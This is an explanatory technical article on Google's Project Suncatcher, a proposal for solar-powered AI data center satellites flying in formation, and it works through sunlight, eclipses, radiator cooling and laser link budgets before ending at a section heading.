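# Project Suncatcher, Google's design for AI data centers in orbit

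## What Google proposed and why

Project Suncatcher is a Google research program on moving AI computing into orbit. Its design uses many small solar-powered satellites that carry Google's own AI chips, fly within a few hundred meters of their neighbors, and exchange data by laser so that they work as one computer. The program belongs to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, whose senior director is Travis Beals.

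Google announced Project Suncatcher on 4 November 2025. Its short notice, *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), compared the project to the company's work on self-driving cars and quantum computers, which also began well before anyone could be sure of success. Beals (2025) explained the reasoning at more length in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) worked through the engineering design and reported the first laboratory tests in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a preprint (a paper released before outside experts have reviewed it).

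People at Google have differed in how confident they sound about the project. "As with all the moonshots, there's no certainty," Beals said in Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told Fox News a month after the announcement that Google would soon begin building AI data centers in space, as Rogelberg (2026) reported. Beals's version is closer to the facts. After its October 2026 launch, Google had one refrigerator-sized prototype with four chips in orbit, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

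### Chips, data centers and orbits

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips and the power supply, cooling and wiring they need. Google's chip for this work is the tensor processing unit, or TPU, whose circuits multiply large grids of numbers extremely fast. This multiplication makes up most of the computation in the neural networks behind modern AI.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training means creating a model. Thousands of chips process example data, measure how far the model's output is from the right answer, and adjust billions of internal numbers to bring it closer. They have to share these adjustments constantly. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Each request needs far fewer chips and doesn't depend on other requests.

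Inside Google's data centers, each TPU chip exchanges data with others at hundreds of gigabits per second over a dedicated optical network. Commercial laser links for satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total, which would be too slow for a training job whose chips were spread over several satellites.

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. At 650 kilometers, the height in Google's worked example, a satellite circles the planet in about 98 minutes, and in many low orbits it spends roughly a third of each lap in Earth's shadow. In a dawn–dusk orbit, a satellite stays in sunlight almost all the time because it follows the line on the ground where day meets night, with the Sun always off to one side. At the right height and tilt, the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit once a year, which keeps it from drifting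 out of line with the Sun as Earth travels around the Sun.

### Why the computing would go to the power

The case for Suncatcher starts with the demand for electricity. The energy that Google's Gemini models use per query fell 33-fold in a single year, but the use of AI products grew faster, so data centers needed more energy in total. Google has already backed nuclear, fusion and geothermal projects on the ground. Some data center builders have begun to supply their own power, at extra cost, instead of waiting for the grid. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* raises the question of where the best place is for a data center that will be off the grid anyway.

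Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that the Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. Satellites near Earth would catch only a sliver of that, so the comparison doesn't help much. Their more useful claim is that the dawn–dusk band of low orbits has room for terawatts of computing. By their ratio, humanity produces less than four terawatts of electricity, so even a few terawatts in orbit would be a huge expansion. But they give no calculation for the orbital capacity, so it is hard to know how reliable the claim is.

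In the right orbit, a solar panel receives up to eight times as much solar energy per year as the same panel at mid-latitude on Earth, because it is almost always in sunlight and has no clouds or air above it. The steady supply also means the satellite needs less battery capacity.

The preprint traces the idea of collecting this energy to "Reason", a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov set on a station that gathers solar energy and beams it to the planets. In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser published a technical proposal in *Science* for satellites that would turn sunlight into electricity and send the energy down as microwaves. The main obstacle since then has been getting the power to the ground. A microwave beam spreads on its way down, so the antennas at both ends have to be enormous, and each conversion between electricity and microwaves loses some of the energy.

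Suncatcher's satellites would use the electricity where they collect it and send only data to the ground. A page of generated text is a few kilobytes, which an ordinary radio can easily send. This design works only for uses of electricity where people want the result of a computation and don't care where it runs, and AI is a very large use of this kind.

These arguments don't show that data centers would be cheaper in orbit. Orbit's advantage in sunlight, up to eightfold, has to outweigh the cost of rockets, radiators, and chips that no technician can reach. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch costs could stop being prohibitive at about $200 per kilogram, a price they consider plausible by the mid-2030s. Beals concludes only that neither fundamental physics nor insurmountable economic barriers rule out the concept, so data centers may still stay on the ground.

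### One request, from sunlight to answer

If a chatbot's model ran on a Suncatcher cluster, a ground station would send a user's question by radio to one of the satellites. There, solar panels in near-constant sunlight would power a set of TPUs and the conventional server that manages them.

A large model may not fit on one satellite's chips, in which case several satellites each hold part of it and pass intermediate results to one another by laser. The design aims for about 10 terabits per second per link, a hundred times what the best commercial satellite links carry. To reach that rate, the team wants to use the kind of optical equipment that connects machines in data centers on Earth, which sends many data streams down one beam, each on its own color of light. This equipment needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiving end, but a conventional long-range satellite link delivers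 about one microwatt. A laser beam widens as it travels, so over long distances the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance. The easiest way to increase that power is to fly the satellites closer together.

The satellites would therefore fly in a tight formation. In the published example, 81 satellites fly within a radius of one kilometer, and neighbors come as close as 100 meters to each other. Control software that uses machine learning would keep them in position and prevent collisions.

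Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, and there is no air in orbit to carry it away. Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid moves heat by evaporating and condensing, would take it to radiator panels, which would release it into space as infrared light. Radio is enough to send the answer back to the ground in a pilot project, but a full-scale system would need lasers for this link too, and their beams would have to pass through the turbulent atmosphere.

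The choice of orbit adds a little delay for users. Satellites in a dawn–dusk orbit mostly pass over places where the Sun is rising or setting, so a request from a place where it is midday has to travel farther. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept the delay in exchange for the solar power the orbit provides. Higher orbits would add more delay and cost more to reach.

The team leaves the size of each satellite and the number of TPUs on board to later economic and engineering work. SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, a communications satellite that the preprint uses in its cost comparison, gives a rough idea of scale. Its panels yield an estimated 28 kilowatts. If all 81 satellites in the example cluster matched it, the cluster would have about 2.3 megawatts of power. Beals writes of eventual constellations on the scale of gigawatts, and one gigawatt would take about 440 such clusters, or about 36,000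 satellites.

### Why many small satellites

Another way to build a data center in orbit is as a single enormous structure. The start-up Starcloud has proposed one far larger than any present or planned rocket could carry in one piece. Cables could connect all the chips in such a structure, which would avoid most of the trouble with lasers and formation flight.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give three reasons against building a single large structure in orbit. People or robots would have to assemble it in space, it would be harder to steer out of the way of other objects, and a frame strong enough to hold it together would add complexity and mass, which costs money to launch. Small satellites launch fully assembled, and a cluster can grow by adding more of them.

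These reasons are sensible, but they are judgments. The preprint does not compare the two designs by mass or cost, and the small-satellite design adds overhead because every satellite needs its own thrusters, laser terminals and control electronics. Google avoids having to build one large structure, but it must instead link many satellites and fly them in formation. That may suit a company that builds its own optical networks and writes its own control software. It less clearly suits other companies, and SpaceX, which has asked US regulators for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites, has different strengths.

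The first satellites would be fairly conventional, with separate solar panels, radiators and computing hardware on a standard satellite body. The team expects this to change with mass production. Later satellites might combine power collection, computing and cooling in one structure, much as smartphone makers came to put most of a computer on a single chip. The reason would be to save weight, since a lighter satellite will always cost less in fuel, even when launches are cheap.

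### What the team tested and what it only discussed

The team works backward from a future in which most AI computation happens in space. Its intermediate goal is a system in orbit that performs roughly as well as a data center on Earth, though the preprint doesn't specify the size of that data center or the kind of work it would do. So far, the evidence covers some parts of the system far better than others.

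| Part of the system | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Laser links | Calculated the power budget, and sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short path on a laboratory bench |
| Radiation | Put a Trillium TPU (Google's v6e generation) and its host server in a proton beam |
| Formation flight | Simulated the 81-satellite example on a computer |
| Launch price | Extrapolated from SpaceX's past prices, and estimated costs from the published plans for its Starship rocket |
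| Heat removal | Discussion only |
| High-speed links to the ground | Discussion only |
| Failures and repair | Discussion only, with spare chips as the simplest remedy |

Only the first two rows involve hardware. The division also shows in the credits. All nine authors worked at Google. They include Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who conceived the project, and named specialists for orbits, radiation, laser links and launch costs, but none for heat. Two colleagues are thanked for advice on system and thermal design, and Thomas Zurbuchen, a former head of science at NASA, for help with the architecture. Heat removal is a strange problem to postpone for a machine whose chips turn kilowatts of sunlight into heat in a vacuum, though a first feasibility study can't cover everything.

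Smith (2025), in *Google’s “Suncatcher” announced*, describes how his design studio built physically accurate visualizations of the satellites for a pitch to Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who let the project go ahead before Google announced it publicly.

The first widely available version of the preprint is dated 22 November 2025. The team revised it in 2026, citing sources it had consulted as late as June. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that the team had also published a peer-reviewed analysis.

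The main figures are the same in both versions of the preprint: 81 satellites, links of about 10 terabits per second, and $200 per kilogram. The most important change concerns radiation. In the first version, the memory stacked beside the processor was the part most prone to sudden errors, at a rate of about one per 10 million inferences, and these were mainly errors that the hardware detects. In the revision, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead name the processor's own logic and on-chip memory, and put the rate at one per 3 million inferences. The typical error is now a wrong result that no check reports. Undetected errors are worse, especially in training, where a bad number can spread through the model before anyone notices.

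The revision also corrects the formula for how a laser beam spreads by a factor of two, which halves the maximum distance at which two satellites can run several beams side by side. Sixteen parallel beams now require a gap of no more than 320 meters, down from 630. Neighboring satellites in the example cluster fly closer than that, so the design still works, but the paper no longer includes an option with 64 beams. The launch price forecast is unchanged but carries stronger warnings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues now stress that the result depends heavily on the chosen starting point, and that they are estimating what the economics could support rather than predicting what anyone will charge.

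As its next step, Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, built with the satellite company Planet. One launched ahead of that date, and Beals (2026) announced it on 1 October in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. By the end of the month, the satellite had returned its first AI response, which Beals (2026) described in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* as the first from a data center TPU in orbit.

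## Collecting sunlight and getting rid of heat

A Suncatcher satellite would turn nearly all the electricity from its solar panels into heat, and its radiators would have to emit that heat as fast as the satellite produces it. The size and weight of the panels and radiators therefore limit how much computing one satellite can do.

### How much more sunlight a panel gets in orbit

Above the atmosphere, a surface directly facing the Sun receives about 1.361 kilowatts per square meter. Over a year of uninterrupted sunlight, that comes to about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put this at up to eight times what a panel at mid-latitude on Earth receives. That implies about 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter on the ground, or an average of 170 watts per square meter over day and night.

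An eightfold advantage for orbit is believable when the comparison is with a place that has ordinary weather. At a latitude of 45 degrees, nights and slanting light reduce the average sunlight on level ground to about 300 watts per square meter before the air absorbs any. Orbit therefore gets about four and a half times as much sunlight even without counting the atmosphere. The ratio rises to eight if air and clouds block a little over 40 percent of the light that would otherwise reach the ground.

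Orbit has a much smaller advantage over a desert site. At 25 degrees, roughly the latitude of the central Sahara, sunlight averages about 375 watts per square meter before it passes through the atmosphere. If a dry sky lets three quarters of that through, the ground receives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, and orbit receives a little under five times as much. Both estimates are for panels that lie flat. Panels that tilt toward the Sun or follow it across the sky would collect more, which would shrink orbit's advantage further.

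Anyone who can choose where to put a solar farm will avoid cloudy places, so five is probably a fairer number than eight. But the desert panel produces nothing at night, which yearly totals don't show. A data center that ran on it alone would need batteries to last until morning, while a satellite in Suncatcher's orbit is never in darkness for more than about 20 minutes at a time.

### The eclipse season

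Those 20 minutes occur because the orbit does not always face the Sun directly. Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of a dawn–dusk orbit at a steady rate that matches the Sun's average motion, but the Sun's actual position varies around that average. Because Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees, the Sun moves that far north of the equator by June and that far south by December. The orbit is also tilted, by about 8 degrees from the poles, because the bulge would not turn an orbit that passed directly over them. Near one solstice the two angles add up, leaving the Sun only about 59 degrees above the orbital plane instead of the ideal 90.

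At an altitude of 650 kilometers, a satellite stays clear of Earth's shadow for the whole lap only if the Sun stands at least 65 degrees above that plane. (The sine of this angle is Earth's radius divided by the radius of the orbit, or 6,378/7,028 = 0.9075.) When the Sun is lower, the share of each lap in shadow follows from the same geometry. At the solstice it is

(1/π) × arccos(√(1 − 0.9075²) / cos 58.6°) ≈ 0.20

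A fifth of a 98-minute lap is just under 20 minutes.

In *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, Cooper and Nikas (2026) applied this formula to every day of the year. They found that eclipses in Suncatcher's orbit occur on 87 days, last up to 19.7 minutes each and total 338 hours a year, which leaves the satellite in sunlight 96.2 percent of the time. They also simulated several similar orbits with a fuller model of gravity and of Earth's shadow, and the yearly totals were only 8 to 23 hours lower.

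NASA's solar telescope IRIS flies between 620 and 670 kilometers, very close to Suncatcher's planned height. Its operators report no eclipses from the start of February to the end of October, which roughly matches the formula's predicted eclipse season of 7 November to 3 February. *The BRITE Constellation nanosatellite mission* (2016) describes two small Austrian astronomy satellites that also pass through shadow between November and February, for about 20 minutes of each 100-minute orbit. In shadow, they run on batteries, and the star-sighting cameras they use to orient themselves do not work fully.

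Some studies of orbital data centers leave out eclipses. Turyshev's comparison of orbits in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists an eclipse time of about zero for a dawn–dusk orbit at 600 kilometers, but Cooper and Nikas calculate that this orbit would have eclipses of up to 20.7 minutes per lap on 92 days a year. In a news article, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, Rojas (2026) similarly writes that the test satellite's orbit removes the need for heavy batteries. A full-size satellite could do without them only if its chips could stop working during eclipses.

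To run at full load through the longest eclipse, the 28-kilowatt satellite in the preprint's cost comparison would need about 9.2 kilowatt-hours of stored energy. According to Turyshev, spacecraft batteries store 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram, operators drain only 30 to 80 percent of the charge so that the cells last, and 70 to 90 percent of the original capacity remains by the end of the mission. With these ranges, the battery would weigh between about 50 and 290 kilograms. SpaceX's entire Starlink v2 mini satellite, the source of the 28-kilowatt figure, weighs 575 kilograms.

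The true figure would probably be toward the lower end. Suncatcher's batteries would go through about 1,300 cycles a year, compared with about 5,400 in an orbit with an eclipse on every lap, so operators could drain them further in each cycle.

The panels would also have to recharge the battery while they power the chips. On the worst days they are in sunlight for only four fifths of each orbit. If the battery loses a tenth of the energy put into it, the panels must then deliver 28 percent more power than the equipment uses. A 28-kilowatt array could therefore run only about 22 kilowatts of equipment around the clock, with no power to spare. Panels fixed parallel to the plane of the orbit, unable to turn toward the Sun, would lose another 15 percent in the same season because the light would reach them at an angle.

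The other option is to pause computing during eclipses. The pauses would take up less than 4 percent of the year, and a training job could save its progress before each one and resume afterward. Pausing would work less well for a chatbot, whose users expect an immediate answer. Satellites within a kilometer of one another enter the shadow within a fraction of a second of each other, so none in the cluster could take over the work, and requests would have to go to the ground or to another cluster.

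That other cluster could have the opposite eclipse season. A satellite that crosses the equator northbound at 6 in the morning, local time, has its eclipses around December, and one that crosses northbound at 6 in the evening has them around June. Two such clusters could cover for each other all year, although they would circle Earth in opposite directions.

Pausing also creates a thermal problem. Exposed hardware cools by tens of degrees within minutes of entering the shadow, so the satellite may need electric heaters while it has no solar power. The first version of the preprint does not include a battery size or a plan for the eclipses.

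Cooper and Nikas found that a dawn–dusk satellite can avoid eclipses and stay in sunlight all year if it orbits at about 1,400 kilometers or higher. But that height lies inside the inner radiation belt, a zone of trapped high-energy protons, and a dead satellite there would take centuries to fall back to Earth. Nearly three months of short eclipses each year in a lower orbit seem a minor drawback compared with those two problems.

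### From 105 square meters of panel to 28 kilowatts

SpaceX hasn't published how much power a Starlink v2 mini's solar panels produce, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated it from the panels' area, about 105 square meters. Outside analysts had worked out that area partly from how bright the satellites look from the ground. When the panels face the Sun squarely, 143 kilowatts of sunlight fall on them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed that solar cells cover 90 percent of the surface, and so receive 129 kilowatts, and that the cells convert 22 percent of that into electricity, which gives about 28 kilowatts.

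This is the output of new panels under ideal conditions. Turyshev assumes that radiation and wear leave panels with 75 to 95 percent of their original power at the end of a mission, and that conversion and wiring deliver 88 to 95 percent of what the panels produce. With those losses, the satellite would have 19 to 26 kilowatts at the end of its life. Some of that power has to run pumps, thrusters, laser terminals and control electronics. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes 1.25 watts of total power for every watt of computing, which would leave 15 to 20 kilowatts for chips and their servers.

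The panels reflect the rest of the sunlight or turn it into heat, which they radiate from their front and back. As long as the panels stand away from the body of the satellite, that heat hardly affects the chips. The radiators have to shed the 28 kilowatts that the panels deliver as electricity.

### How large the radiator has to be

In a vacuum, heat can leave a satellite for good only as radiation. The amount follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

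P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which are measured from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the ratio of the heat the surface radiates to what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

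A surface at 300 kelvins (27 °C) emits about 410 watts per square meter, so radiating 28 kilowatts of heat takes about 68 square meters of surface. A flat panel that radiates from both faces can be half that size, 34 square meters, which is about a third of the area of the solar panels.

Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, raising the radiator from 300 to 350 kelvins, an increase of only a sixth, nearly halves the area needed. The table shows the radiating surface needed for 28 kilowatts at several temperatures, first with nothing in the way and then under less ideal conditions. The second case follows *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* in assuming that other parts of the satellite cut the emission by 15 percent and that each square meter absorbs 150 watts from its surroundings.

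| Radiator temperature | Area, ideal | Area, with obstruction and absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 68 m² | 139 m² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 52 m² | 92 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 37 m² | 56 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 21 m² | 29 m² |

Absorbed heat increases the required area most when a radiator is cool. At 300 kelvins the area doubles, because the radiator emits little heat and the 150 watts it absorbs cancel much of that output. At 400 kelvins the area grows by only about a third.

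Most of that unwanted heat comes from the Sun and Earth. In direct sunlight, even a white surface that absorbs only 15 percent of the light takes in about 200 watts per square meter, half of what it emits at 300 kelvins. A dark surface that absorbs 90 percent takes in more than it can emit at 350 kelvins, so it would heat the satellite instead of cooling it. Earth is a weaker source but covers much of the sky, and it emits an average of about 240 watts per square meter in infrared. At 650 kilometers, a radiator facing straight down would absorb around 180 watts per square meter of this, and one edge-on to the ground would absorb around 50. Sunlight reflected from clouds and ice adds a little more.

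The dawn–dusk orbit helps with cooling because the Sun is always to one side and Earth is below. The back of a panel that faces the Sun is in shade, edge-on to the ground, and open to deep space. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests building the radiators into this surface, which would also save the weight of separate structures that unfold in orbit. Such a radiator would absorb far less than 150 watts per square meter from outside, but it could radiate from only one face, and the warm solar cells on the other side would pass heat into it.

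Weight is harder to estimate than area. Turyshev estimates that complete radiators, including pipes, supports and puncture protection, weigh 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter. At 5 kilograms per square meter, the 56 square meters listed in the table for 350 kelvins would weigh 280 kilograms, nearly half as much as an entire Starlink v2 mini. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a 2-by-3-meter radiator that gets rid of 2 kilowatts and weighs about 5 kilograms, or 0.8 kilograms per square meter. The area is generous for that much heat, but the weight per square meter is less than half of Turyshev's lowest figure, so it may leave out much of the plumbing and protection that a long mission would need.

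### From the chip to the radiator

An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, but the surface of a package 5 centimeters square radiates only about 2 watts at 80 °C. The heat therefore has to spread over an area hundreds of times larger, and the temperature drops a few degrees at each step on the way.

Heat first passes from the chip to the metal that cools it. Two surfaces that look flat touch only at scattered points. On Earth, air in the gaps carries some of the heat across, but in orbit they contain no air. A thermal interface material, such as a soft pad, a paste or a layer of solder, fills the gaps. It has to survive years of warming and cooling without cracking, and it must not give off vapors that could settle on mirrors and lenses.

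In a heat pipe, liquid boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. A fine wick then draws it back to the hot end, much as a paper towel soaks up water, so the pipe needs no pump or gravity. If a chip boils the liquid away faster than the wick can return it, the hot end dries out and the cooling fails.

The last step is across the radiator panel, from the pipes to the areas between them. Turyshev adds up the temperature drops at each step to show why a designer can't just choose a hot radiator. A radiator at 350 kelvins is at 77 °C, and the chip must be hotter than that by the sum of the drops. If a chip had to stay below 85 °C and the drops totaled 30 degrees, the radiator could reach only 55 °C, or 328 kelvins. Better interface materials and heat pipes would therefore reduce the radiator's weight. Chips that tolerate more heat would too, although hot chips waste more power and wear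 out sooner.

A pumped loop of liquid can carry more heat over longer distances. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, removing 28 kilowatts takes a flow of about two thirds of a liter per second. With a pressure drop of about one atmosphere around the loop and a pump that is 50 percent efficient, the pump draws only about 130 watts. Limiting the warming to 5 degrees, to keep the chips cooler, would take twice the flow. Doubling the flow roughly quadruples the pressure drop, so the pump would need about eight times the power, around a kilowatt.

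Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would prefer passive parts because they are more reliable. If a pump stopped, the hardware could overheat quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of a 25-kilogram computing unit that loses its cooling while drawing 5 kilowatts. The unit warms by 0.4 degrees per second, so it uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Operators on the ground could not react in time, so the hardware would have to cut its own power.

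Punctures are another reason. Specks of dust and debris hit every satellite, and the expected number of hits on a radiator grows with its area and its time in orbit. If a radiator of 50 square meters has a 90 percent chance of finishing its mission without a puncture, then under the same conditions a radiator of 2,500 square meters, the size Turyshev calculates for one megawatt of computing, has a chance of about 0.5 percent. If one loop of liquid served that whole surface, a leak anywhere could disable everything. Separate heat pipes limit the damage because each is a sealed tube, so a hole empties only one. Splitting the megawatt among dozens of satellites has a similar effect, an advantage of Google's small satellites that the preprint doesn't mention.

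*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* proposes pumped water anyway, partly because the water also shields the electronics from radiation. The design relies on continuous sunlight to keep the water from freezing. If the chips also stopped during a 20-minute eclipse, a lightweight radiator could cool from 77 °C to the freezing point in about 15 minutes. To prevent this, the satellite would need batteries to keep the chips running, heaters, or a coolant with a lower freezing point.

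### Whether satellites would block each other's heat

In a tight cluster, some of the infrared light from one satellite's radiators will hit its neighbors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise this concern about formations denser than their example. They don't give the size of the effect, but it is easy to estimate.

In the 81-satellite example, all the satellites lie in the orbital plane, inside an ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer wide. If each had 105 square meters of panels, the panels would cover about half a percent of that ellipse. The panels face the Sun, so their fronts and backs point away from the orbital plane, and neighboring satellites are beside them, edge-on. Even if a radiator pointed straight at a satellite 100 meters away, that satellite would block only about 0.3 percent of the radiator's heat.

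Satellites would block each other's sunlight and heat significantly if Google packed far more of them into the same space, for instance in layers one behind another, because the light comes in and much of the heat goes out across the same plane. In the natural orbits the preprint describes, a cluster that needs more power has to grow wider, and the number of satellites rises with the square of the cluster's radius.

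### The objection that cooling makes the idea unworkable

A data center in orbit has to radiate its heat away, because space has almost no matter to carry heat off as cold air or water would. The vacuum in a flask keeps coffee hot in the same way. Many people conclude that an orbital data center would overheat, and that the radiators needed to prevent this would be too large to launch.

Turyshev, who is far from an enthusiast, calculates that one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiator and 5,640 square meters of solar panels. Both areas grow in proportion to power, so the radiator stays less than half the size of the solar array at any scale. Anyone who accepts that a company can launch the panels therefore has little reason to think that the size of the radiators rules the project out.

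Any object in sunlight warms up until it emits as much energy as it absorbs, and running chips on solar power adds nothing to that total. A solar panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight, emits well from both faces and sends its electricity elsewhere settles at about 38 °C. If the chips were fixed to its back, the electricity would turn to heat there and the panel would settle at about 58 °C. Earth's infrared would add a few degrees. The 105 square meters of panel would radiate all 28 kilowatts of the chips' heat without a separate radiator.

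*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite with thousands of panels in a long row, which together would supply 16 megawatts. Each panel carries solar cells and chips and also serves as the radiator, and the cooling system has no moving parts. Google applied for a patent on a similar module in May 2025. It has solar cells on one side of a panel, power wiring on the other, an AI chip next to the panel, and a layer of heat pipes to radiate the heat. The patent office granted the patent on 10 November 2026, according to Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling*.

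Integration creates other problems. A chip that draws 300 watts would need the output of about 1.1 square meters of panel, and its heat would have to spread evenly over the same area. The chip itself would run well above 58 °C. The solar cells would be 20 degrees warmer than before, which lowers their output. The chips would also sit about a meter apart, although designers of AI computers usually want them as close together as possible. A patent does not show that a working module can overcome any of these problems.

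Some engineers count cooling as an advantage of orbit. Paul Kostek, a systems engineer quoted in Live Science's *'Putting the servers in orbit is a stupid idea'*, points out that a data center in space could radiate its heat away without using water. In the same article, Joe Morgan, an executive at the data center company Patmos, dismisses data centers in orbit because of repairs and communication delays, but doesn't argue that the chips would overheat.

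Cooling data centers in orbit saves water, but it may save no energy once all overhead is counted. The modern facilities on the ground in Google's cost comparison use 1.09 to 1.4 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers, so cooling and all other overhead take between 8 and 29 percent of the total. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* cites a figure of 58 percent for cooling alone, which would exaggerate the saving for these facilities. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes that a satellite uses 1.25 units for every unit that reaches its computers, which is in the middle of the range for the facilities on the ground.

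The objection still holds for weight. Turyshev's panels, batteries and radiators weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. If his radiators weigh 5 kilograms per square meter, they account for 12.5 of those kilograms, over two fifths of the total, and each kilogram adds to the launch price. NPR reported that the chips on Google's October 2026 test satellite run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, and Beals told reporters that the radiators were among the heaviest parts on board.

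The preprint gives few details of how Google would keep the weight down. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the chips would run at "nominal temperatures" and call for better interface materials and ways of moving heat, but they do not specify the radiators' area, weight or temperature. Temperature is the most important of these. In the table's less ideal column, a satellite with radiators at 300 kelvins needs 83 square meters more radiating surface than one with radiators at 350. At 5 kilograms per square meter, that adds about 415 kilograms, nearly three quarters of the weight of the Starlink satellite used for the preprint's lowest cost estimate.

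## Laser links fast enough to join chips on different satellites

A satellite with as much power as a Starlink v2 mini could run perhaps 50 or 60 AI chips, but training a large model takes thousands. Any job too big for one satellite has to be split among several that exchange data over laser links, and its chips sit idle whenever the links can't keep up.

### How much data the chips exchange

A Trillium chip has four ports, each of which connects it to one other chip. Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*, the chip's documentation, gives its total link speed as 800 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That is 400 gigabytes (3,200 gigabits) per second each way, or 800 gigabits per second each way for every port. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write of "hundreds of gigabits per second per chip", which is about right for one port but too low for a whole Trillium chip.

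Starlink's laser links, among the fastest in Google's survey of commercial systems, carry about 100 gigabits per second over up to 5,400 kilometers. That is an eighth of the capacity of one port on one chip. Faster links are physically possible, and NASA's TBIRD mission reached 200 gigabits per second between orbit and the ground in 2023, but that is still a fiftieth of 10 terabits.

The target of about 10 terabits per second per link makes sense if each satellite carries a sizable part of one of Google's existing machines. Trillium chips work in pods of 256, arranged in a 16-by-16 grid. Opposite edges of the grid also connect, so the last chip in each row links to the first. Suppose four satellites share a pod, each carrying an 8-by-8 block of chips. Neighboring blocks meet along two edges, once in the middle of the grid and once where it wraps around, which makes 16 connections between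 their satellites. Each connection carries 800 gigabits per second, so the laser link has to carry 12.8 terabits per second each way.

| Connection | Gigabits per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Commercial satellite laser links | 1 to 100 |
| One port of a Trillium chip | 800 |
| All four ports of a Trillium chip | 3,200 |
| Suncatcher's target for one laser link | about 10,000 |
| Link between two satellites that each hold a quarter of a pod | 12,800 |

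Suppose 81 satellites are training a model with 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and each holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the satellites have to average their adjustments, usually by passing partial sums around a ring. At two bytes per parameter, each satellite has to send about 400 gigabytes. If each satellite had 64 Trillium chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed and processed 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, the computing would take only about 1.3 seconds. Sending the data over today's links, at 100 gigabits per second, would take 32 seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. At 9.6 terabits per second, it would take a third of a second.

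DiLoCo, a training method that needs less communication, may be a way around this. It lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite it as one way to cope with network faults. If the satellites in the example synchronized once every 500 steps, a 100-gigabit link would add only about 5 percent to the training time. But the first DiLoCo experiments used models far smaller than 100 billion parameters, and the method doesn't help when a model is too big for one satellite's memory, because the satellites then have to exchange intermediate results many times for every word.

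### How much light reaches the other satellite

Engineers use a link budget to calculate how much of a laser's light the receiving telescope catches:

P_R = P_T · G_T · G_R · (λ/4πd)² · L

P_R is the received power and P_T the transmitted power, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set at 5 watts, the output of a commercial optical amplifier. The distance is d, and λ is the wavelength, 1.55 micrometers, in the infrared band that fiber networks use. G_T and G_R are the gains of the two telescopes, which measure how much they concentrate light compared with a source that shines equally in all directions. For telescopes 10 centimeters across, each gain is 105.1 decibels, or a factor of about 3.2 × 10¹⁰. L covers other losses of 3 decibels, which halve the received power.

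For two satellites 5,000 kilometers apart, the calculation is

P_R = 5 × (3.24 × 10¹⁰)² × (1.55 × 10⁻⁶ / (4π × 5 × 10⁶))² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ watts

Only about one part in three million of the light reaches the receiver, because the beam has spread to a radius of at least 95 meters. *Low-Latency MoE Inference in Space Data Centers* (2026), a study of AI models split across satellite clusters, gives the same relation in terms of the telescopes' diameters. With Google's values, the received power is again 1.6 microwatts if the telescopes are 80 percent efficient.

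When data is sent by switching the laser on and off, the simplest method, a good receiver needs about 71 photons to recognize each bit. At 1.6 microwatts, about 12 trillion photons arrive per second, enough for roughly 175 gigabits per second. Starlink's 100 gigabits per second over a similar distance is therefore believable. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) likewise attributes the limits of such links to aiming and to finding the other satellite, rather than to laser power.

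At 300 kilometers, the distance is 16.7 times shorter, so the received power is 278 times higher, or about 0.44 milliwatts.

### Twenty-four colors in one beam

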